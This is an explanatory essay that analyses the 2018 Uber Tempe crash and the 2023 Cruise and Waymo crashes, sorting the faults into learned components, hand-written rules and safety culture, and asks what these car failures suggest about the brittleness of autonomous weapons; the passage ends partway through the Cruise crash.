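# Self-driving car crashes on unusual inputs as evidence about machine brittleness, on roads and in war

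## How a self-driving car works and why its crashes entered the debate on weapons

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers and regulators prefer the term automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on. Such systems have been used outside test tracks for years. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, reported in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026. Some automated cars have crashed, and investigators have reconstructed a few of those crashes to the tenth of a second. Probably no other machine that acts on its own in an open environment has left such a detailed public record of its failures. That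 record interests people who study autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

### From the sensors to the brakes

In the classic design, a self-driving car doing 45 miles an hour on a city road uses a chain of separate software modules to respond to a cyclist ahead in its lane. Kapse (2026) lists five in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such chain module by module in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which is still among the clearest accounts of how the modules fit together.

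The car has three main kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up colour and text, which lets the car recognise signs and traffic lights. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echoes. It works through rain, fog and dust. Lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way to produce a precise three-dimensional outline of whatever they hit. The lidar on Uber's car reached a little over 100 metres in every direction, and its radars reached 180 metres in a narrow beam or 65 in a wide one.

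Those distances leave the software little time to react. At 45 miles an hour a car covers 20 metres every second. It needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at a steady 7 metres per second squared, the maximum that Uber's software allowed. If lidar first detects a stationary obstacle at 100 metres, the software has about 70 metres, or three and a half seconds, before it must start braking.

The car's software has to complete six steps in that time. Detection separates an object from the background in the laser points or camera pixels. Classification labels the object, which in Uber's system could be a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Tracking links successive detections, so that the system treats the cyclist as one moving object with a heading and a speed. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will go next. According to the NTSB, Uber's software assigned each object a goal based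 on its label, and a bicycle in a travel lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane with the traffic. The software combined this goal with the cyclist's past positions to produce several possible paths. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, perhaps by slowing down and waiting for a gap in the next lane. Control turns the plan into movements of the throttle, steering and brakes.

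Errors early in this chain cause errors later. If the system mislabels a cyclist, it assumes the wrong goal for the cyclist and so predicts the wrong path. The planner, though working correctly, then steers around a place where the cyclist will not be. Kapse calls this error propagation and lists it among the main weaknesses of modular designs.

Engineers build the links in this chain in different ways. Detection and classification are usually learned. A neural network adjusts its internal numbers over many labelled examples until it labels them correctly. The rest of the chain has traditionally contained far more hand-written logic. Mary Cummings, an engineer who has designed and tested unmanned vehicles, wrote in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that once an algorithm has classified an object, it can call up a set of rules for treating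 that object. Uber's braking limit was a rule of this sort, chosen by people, and so, on the NTSB's description, was the goal that came with each label.

"The AI failed" can mean that a network did not recognise something, or that it recognised the thing correctly but a hand-written rule made the car respond wrongly. The two failures need different remedies. They also differ in their relevance to weapons, because a weapon may use the same kind of network as a car but none of the car's rules.

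### Systems that learn the whole task

Newer designs make it harder to tell learned parts from hand-written ones. In the narrowest sense, an end-to-end system is a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. ALVINN, a research vehicle from 1989, steered this way with a network that had only 29 units in its middle layer. The term now covers much more, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Many current systems called end-to-end still produce lists of objects, maps and predicted paths along the way. They count as end-to-end because developers train the parts together to drive well, instead of tuning each part for its own test.

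This approach is meant to avoid losing information between modules. A detector that passes on only a box and the word "bicycle" discards the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which might have helped a planner predict a turn. However, the approach also makes faults harder to locate. Guan and colleagues describe a characteristic failure of learned driving, in which errors compound. A small departure from what the human demonstrators did puts the car in a position that is rare in its training data, where it is more likely to make another error.

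Waymo takes a middle approach. Its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) that helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third component predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Waymo trains these components jointly but keeps objects and road layout as readable intermediate outputs. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" too, so even here the old division does not quite apply.

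Companies disagree about how far to move toward end-to-end learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that it is displacing modular pipelines as the dominant strategy. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial stake in the dispute. The companies' systems may differ less than the dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Waymo's vision-language component closely resembles what Tesla and the British firm Wayve say they are building. The shift toward end-to-end learning means that the older the car in a crash report, the easier it is to identify which component failed.

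### Who is driving

Journalists often call two different kinds of product "self-driving". *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3.

Software below this boundary is called driver assistance. It steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch and remains responsible. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system can do both at once. Above the boundary, the system does all the driving, at least for a while. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready, but the car works only in limited areas or conditions. A Level 5 car would work everywhere. These are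 the definitions in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA summarizes them for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor" at the bottom of the scale and "System Drives, You Ride" at the top.

When a driver-assistance car hits something, both the software and the person who should have been watching it have failed, so the crash is weaker evidence about what the software would do alone. Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, and Tesla's best-known crashes are of this kind. But the company no longer offers only driver assistance. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how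 Tesla had certified them.

NHTSA's order counts a prototype as an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator sits in it. By that standard, the Uber car of 2018 was automated even though it had an operator.

### What "unusual" means

Every automated driving system is designed for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 miles an hour. It ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow but allowed driving in the dark. The software enforced only some of these limits. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the software would not engage off a mapped route, but the human operator had to monitor the weather.

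A car can stay well inside its domain and still encounter something its training did not cover. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. The shift can change the whole image, as fog does, or only a small part of it, as a cyclist in a dinosaur costume does.

An edge case, or "corner case", is a rare situation that the designers did not foresee or that the training data hardly contain. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define it by the data alone. For them an observation x with label y is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the data the system learned from. Whether a situation is a corner case therefore depends on the training data. They point out that an earlier catalogue listed the traffic jam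 as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had Level 3 systems on the road that work only in traffic jams. A corner case also stops being one once someone adds enough examples of it to the training set. This definition suits learned components but is less useful for hand-written rules, where the gap is a situation the programmer did not think of.

Adding examples of unusual situations does not fully solve the problem, because there are so many kinds. Each kind is rare, but together they are common, a pattern called the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation on the road, and each occurs once in ten million miles. Hardly any driver would ever encounter a particular kind. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter about 2,000 unusual situations every week, but any one kind only about once in five weeks.

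How much this matters depends on brittleness, a sharp loss of performance, often without warning, on inputs slightly outside those a system was built or trained for. Human drivers also get worse in fog, but mostly gradually, and they know it is foggy. Cummings gives the examples of lane markings half covered by snow and a traffic sign behind a branch. Her 2021 view of what computer vision can do is dated, but the definition still holds. It is now less clear where the brittleness lies, and the answer may differ between cars. Cummings locates it in learned perception. Guan and colleagues describe brittle interfaces between modules, and Waymo writes of "brittle human priors", the assumptions that engineers write in by hand and that the company wants to replace with learning.

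Schmidt and colleagues list several ways an input can be unusual. Sometimes the object is unknown, like an animal that appears nowhere in the training data. Sometimes a familiar object turns up in an unexpected place, such as a cyclist on a motorway. They observe that a network that has learned to rely on location may treat the cyclist as something unknown, while one that ignores location will have no difficulty. And sometimes every object is familiar and in its usual place, and only the order of events is new. For example, a van door opens, a cyclist swerves, a bag falls off the bicycle, and the cyclist turns back into the traffic to fetch it. A single camera frame might show nothing unusual. Better recognition of bicycles would not help much in this case, because any failure would be in prediction or planning.

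### Who investigates, and what analysts infer

Two American agencies produce most of the public evidence. The NTSB is independent of the regulators, and Congress requires it to find the probable cause of transport accidents and recommend changes. It doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its findings are detailed, but they rely on the companies' cooperation. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the summary of events that investigators used, and staff from Uber and Volvo, the vehicle's manufacturer, sat in the NTSB's working group on the automation.

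NHTSA handles defects and recalls. A recall of driving software usually means an update, so the cars need not be off the road for long. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report crashes in which automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The current order gives companies five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes that end in a tow or cause lesser property damage, so the public count of small crashes is more complete for driverless cars than for cars with driver assistance.

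Armed forces publish little about how their autonomous systems fail, so analysts such as Cummings turn to cars. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written after she had served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, she drew lessons from car crashes for AI in general and named the Defense Department among the bodies that lack the expertise to oversee it. She has also made the argument about weapons directly. The argument treats roads as the easy case because they have maps and traffic law, most other drivers are trying to avoid a collision, and a large fleet sends back data from millions of miles of driving a week. If software still fails there on slightly unusual inputs, a weapon built on similar software should do worse in a cluttered place it has hardly any data about, against an enemy who wants it to fail. The inference holds only if the crashes came from unusual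 inputs rather than a bad rule or a careless company, if the weakness persists after repairs, and if weapons resemble cars in the respects that caused the failures.

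## The 2018 Uber crash: an object the software could not settle on

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo sport utility vehicle hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with an automated driving system that was still in development, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes.

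The NTSB found that the car had detected her, so whatever went wrong came after detection. The car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the end. This ruled out an early theory that the car had failed to detect her in the dark. Dashboard video shows her only in the last two seconds. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), which appeared about two months after the crash, called it "still unknown" why Uber's systems had been unable to detect her, and tested several object-recognition programs on the same footage. The street was brighter than the video suggests. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres.

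### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's computer logged each label the software gave the object ahead and each path the software predicted for it. The labels and paths below come from the NTSB's table. The distances are estimates, accurate to about two metres, based on the recorded speeds and two positions investigators worked out.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
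| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 50 m | Vehicle and other by turns | Left lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | 48 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 46 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
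| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

All this time Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. Judging by the lane widths, she covered about nine metres in the 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace of 1.6 metres per second. The table contains no prediction that she would cross the road, and until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

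The entry at 1.5 seconds shows how much harm a wrong prediction can do. The software now placed her partly in the car's lane but standing still, so it planned to steer around her on the right. She was actually walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car toward where she was heading. The software calculated 0.3 seconds later that the plan would no longer work.

The car did slow slightly in these seconds, from 44.8 to 43.2 miles an hour, but it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not for her.

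### From wrong labels to wrong paths

The wrong labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement, under rules that the NTSB describes. Mislabeling alone need not have led to a death, since a car should avoid hitting a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

Whenever an object's label changed, Uber's software treated the object as new and stopped using its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Software needs at least two positions to work out an object's speed and direction. Herzberg's label changed at least seven times. Each time, the software lost the evidence that she was moving sideways, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

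When a label lasted for a moment, the software used the goal associated with that label to predict the object's path. After classifying Herzberg as a "vehicle" in the left lane for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would continue up that lane, parallel to the car and safely beside it. When the label changed, it went back to predicting that she would stay still. The software switched between these two wrong predictions for more than a second.

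The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" because it could not identify them. It treated them as fixed at their current position and ignored them as obstacles unless that position was directly in the car's path. A driver who sees an unidentified shape moving near the road would normally slow down, but Uber's software gave less weight to objects it couldn't identify than to those it could.

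Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted a crossing. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB wrote that it "might" predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept detecting the person and kept the label "pedestrian" throughout.

Accounts differ on whether the system could have labeled her a pedestrian at all. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which drew on documents released before the final report, says that the system could use that label only near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote in the final report's analysis that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. Elsewhere in the report, however, investigators attributed the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. If Uber did restrict the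 label to areas near crosswalks, a written rule helped cause the wrong labels as well as the wrong paths.

A much cruder program that ignored labels and extended a straight line through the object's last few positions might have done better. By 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away, Herzberg had moved about three metres sideways since the first detection, from the turn lanes into the left through lane. The line would have run into the car's lane. Such a program would also predict many collisions that never happened, for example with people who walk to the edge of a lane and wait. Taking an object's likely goal into account helps avoid these false predictions. But Uber's software gave more weight to the assumed goal than to the sensor measurements, and it discarded the earlier measurements each time it changed the object's label.

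### A second without brakes

Uber's software capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Limiting jerk keeps the ride smooth, but the car takes longer to stop.

The NTSB did not publish a stopping distance, but with braking limited to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour, or 19.7 metres per second, needs about 41 metres to stop. Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second and travels about 25 metres. Braking steadily from the remaining 14.8 metres per second takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres. Without the jerk limit, the total would be about 28 metres.

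When lidar first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from her. It could still have stopped about seven metres short of her without exceeding its own limits. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted that she would be fully in the car's way, the car was about 22 metres from her and could no longer stop in time within those limits.

The software classed this situation as an emergency because avoiding a collision would take more braking or more jerk than the limits allowed. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back any braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for no reason. Every driving system has to balance the risk of missing real hazards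 against the risk of braking for false ones. According to the NTSB, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though investigators did not link those crashes to false alarms.

The rule made little sense for a real hazard. An emergency was by definition a collision that the permitted braking could no longer prevent, and a second without braking only brought the car closer. Waiting could help only if the hazard was a false alarm, a way around appeared, the obstacle moved away or the operator acted. Yet the NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator when the second began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

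Once the second was over, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound the alarm and slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

A rough calculation, again not the NTSB's, suggests that how much these rules raised the impact speed depends mostly on the jerk limit. If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact under its existing limits, it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Under the looser jerk limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, a rate that stops a car doing 43 miles an hour in about 21 metres. That is roughly the distance that was left when the software classed the collision as unavoidable, so the brakes could almost have prevented it.

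The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both systems at once.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. In the simulation the brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That was usually enough, because the car just had to slow enough for her to walk clear.

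Volvo had a commercial interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the top speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

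### The operator and the company

Uber had given up these safeguards, assuming that a person in the driver's seat would make up for their absence. It required the operator to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, ready to take over.

A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In about the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five, covering nearly the whole period in which the software was changing its label for the object. According to a streaming service's records, a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

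The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, gave a different account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but according to its log she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports her claim that Uber had told her to monitor the messaging service Slack continuously. Uber said she was to do so only when not driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had switched it off.

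An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

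This finding concerns a supervised test and is less informative about what the machine would do alone. With nobody in the driver's seat, the software would have behaved the same way and Herzberg would still have died. For anyone interested in autonomous weapons, the software's behavior matters more than the operator's phone.

Vasquez's behaviour as the operator does matter for a different claim, that a human supervisor can make an unreliable machine safe. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has come to rely on it. Research in aviation and industrial control suggests that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. On her first loop that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without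 incident, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

Uber had made complacency more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then moved to one person, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Even so, supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, which could have shown who was using a phone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

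The company had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its staff instead had a list of company values, including "a bias for action", according to IEEE Spectrum. Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice, and no state body had collected safety information from the companies.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* quotes the chair of the NTSB, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. But prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

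### Which part failed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had addressed almost everything that had gone wrong. The table sorts the faults by kind and shows what Uber did about each.

| Fault | Kind | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Labels kept changing | Probably a learned component | New software labelled her a pedestrian in Uber's simulation |
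| Each new label wiped the object's history | Written rule | History survives a change of label |
| "Other" objects counted as standing still | Written rule | Earlier positions feed into predicted paths |
| No goal of crossing away from crosswalks | Written rule | Crossing mid-block is a possible goal |
| One second of suppressed braking | Written rule | Uber removed it |
| No hard braking merely to soften an impact | Written rule | The car brakes hard in this case too |
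| Tight limit on jerk | Written rule | Limit raised from 5 to 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Safety culture | It stays on, and Uber's radars use another frequency |
| Operator looking at her phone | Human supervision | A camera sounds a chime and reports her to a supervisor |
| One operator per car, with few checks | Safety culture | Two operators per car |
| No safety manager or safety plan | Safety culture | A separate safety department |

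Only the unstable labels suggest that a learned component was involved, and that evidence is incomplete. The NTSB did not publish the classifier's design, training data or confidence in each label. It reported that the software combined three kinds of sensor under a scheme that ranked some above others and favoured recent observations. The first change of label, from "vehicle" to "other", coincided with a switch from radar to lidar, so some of the changes may have come from the sensor scheme rather than a neural network.

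Most of the faults were written rules, but the number of faults of each kind doesn't show which mattered most. Several single changes could have saved Herzberg, and only one of them, a steady label of "pedestrian", required better recognition. That label might have saved her because the software could then have used her speed to predict a crossing. Keeping her history would probably have saved her even with unstable labels, provided that the software gave her sideways movement enough weight. Leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have saved her too, as would an operator who was watching the road. Dropping the one-second wait would have reduced the speed of impact only slightly unless Uber had also loosened the jerk limit.

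In a simulation, Uber ran the data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But the new version had both better recognition and better rules, so the result doesn't show which improvement was decisive. Uber's engineers also had six months to study the crash before they ran the test.

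Commentators have drawn different lessons from the crash. Abhishek Gupta's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) calls the failure to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks the "major culprit". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) presents the case mainly as a failure of human supervision in a poor safety culture. It also says the system began evasive action 1.5 seconds before impact, but the system only planned to steer right at that moment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists repeated misclassification first, followed by the disabled emergency braking and the inattentive operator.

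In the debate on weapons, people usually tell a simpler story, in which a learned system failed because it met something new. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, writes that a car can give the illusion of safe driving when a scene closely matches its training data, but that serious problems can emerge when it does not. She bases this on cars in San Francisco, not on the Tempe crash. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, she compared a car that wrongly guesses that an obstacle is not a pedestrian with a fighter jet that guesses wrong about its target, and said that either guess can be fatal.

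The Tempe crash is only partly comparable to a weapon misidentifying a target. Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian, and the errors contributed to her death. But if a weapon misclassifies a civilian as a soldier, that label may itself be the reason it fires. Uber's car had no label that made it acceptable to hit something. The software relied on further rules to get from "bicycle" to "safe to drive on", and those rules were wrong.

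The broader claim about brittleness is still defensible, because written rules can be brittle too. Uber's programmers assumed that labels would be stable and that people would cross at crosswalks, and the system failed badly when neither was true. A person in the path of such a machine is in the same danger whether the bad assumption is in a line of code or in a neural network. The crash also fits some engineers' complaint that the brittle parts of a modular system are the connections between modules, since the classifier produced unstable labels and the prediction module could not cope with them.

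But the distinction still matters for weapons, which might share the unstable labels but not Uber's rule about tracking history. It also matters for the remedy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends software that recognises unfamiliar inputs and falls back on cautious behaviour. The car in Tempe hardly needed a special detector for this, because seven or more changes of label in under five seconds were already a sign that something was wrong. The NTSB describes no rule that slowed the car in response.

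### Whether a person crossing mid-block is an edge case

Uber had foreseen jaywalking, so the crash was not an edge case in the sense of something the designers had not anticipated. The company's training course for operators included jaywalking pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed track, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving. But the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

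The crash site also gave reason to expect pedestrians. The median there had brickwork that looked like a footpath, and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. In a statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and said that more than 70 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 percent happen in the dark. By these figures, a pedestrian crossing mid-block at night is close to the typical case that a system for avoiding pedestrian deaths has to handle.

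It is harder to say whether the training data contained few scenes like this one. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side at night, is a less common sight than a person walking. The outline also combines two of the software's categories, which may be why the software kept changing its label. Nobody outside Uber can check this without the training data. But almost any event is rare if it is described in enough detail, so by this reasoning every crash would count as an edge case. It is more useful to ask how broad a class of situations a competent designer should have covered, and "something is moving across the road" is a very broad class.

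Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, or some 560,000 miles if each run covered the whole 11.2-mile loop. The fatal situation need not have been extremely rare, because operators were there to take over when a pedestrian stepped out, and each time one did, the software's weakness had no visible consequence. The tests could have revealed the weakness only if someone had studied those takeovers. *What's my role?*, drawing on an earlier analysis of the accident, lists among Uber's problems that it was slow to learn from its driving data because there was too much to review.

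## The 2023 Cruise crash: failed prediction and a safety manoeuvre that did harm

Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg in good time but predicted the wrong path for her. In 2023, wrong predictions also contributed to collisions between driverless cars and two other vehicles, a bus and a towed pickup truck. Those collisions did little damage, and wrong prediction was almost the only fault involved. The same year, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

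### A bus and a towed pickup truck

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid its front section from the sensors, and then the bus slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. The Robot Report put the car's speed at impact at about 10 miles an hour, and Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

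The rear section of the bus was directly ahead of the car and slowing down, but the software gave more weight to an assumption about the front section, which was out of sight. Keeping hidden objects in memory is normally sensible, since a cyclist who passes behind a van still exists. Here, though, the software kept the front of the bus in memory with outdated motion. A software release from January 12 had introduced the fault, and Cruise replaced that release on all 300 affected cars two days after the collision.

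On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. An empty Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels at the trailing end of the pickup were turned to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch" and says it led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo did not publish the predicted path. A program that expects towed vehicles to line up behind the tow truck would have predicted that the pickup was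 about to leave the lane.

A human driver might also have misjudged such an odd sight, but two in a row probably would not have, because human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. All 444 cars in Waymo's recall had the same flaw, so any of them could have hit that truck. Weapons running identical software would also share their flaws. Shared software also lets a company repair the whole fleet at once, and Waymo had updated every car by January 12.

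### Fifth and Market, October 2, 2023

Much of the public evidence about the crash that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent appended. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two into one timeline and criticised both the car's design and the company's response. Philip Koopman, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also urged caution, noting that Exponent is known for working with defendants and objecting that the published version conceals even the number of cameras on the car.

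At about 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car, which had nobody in it, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across Market Street toward a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

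The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software loses track of her; later detections are intermittent |
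| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0, then rising | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | No more than 7.7 | A check on the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The Cruise car had tracked her and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane. A component that Exponent describes as an end-to-end deep learning model had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, and she left the lane more than two seconds before the car reached the crosswalk.

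Koopman still objects to the acceleration. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a car that speeds up has less time to respond if the prediction is wrong. If the pedestrian had noticed the Nissan, for example, she might have run back into the Cruise car's path. On this view, the fault lay in reducing the safety margin because confidence in the prediction was high.

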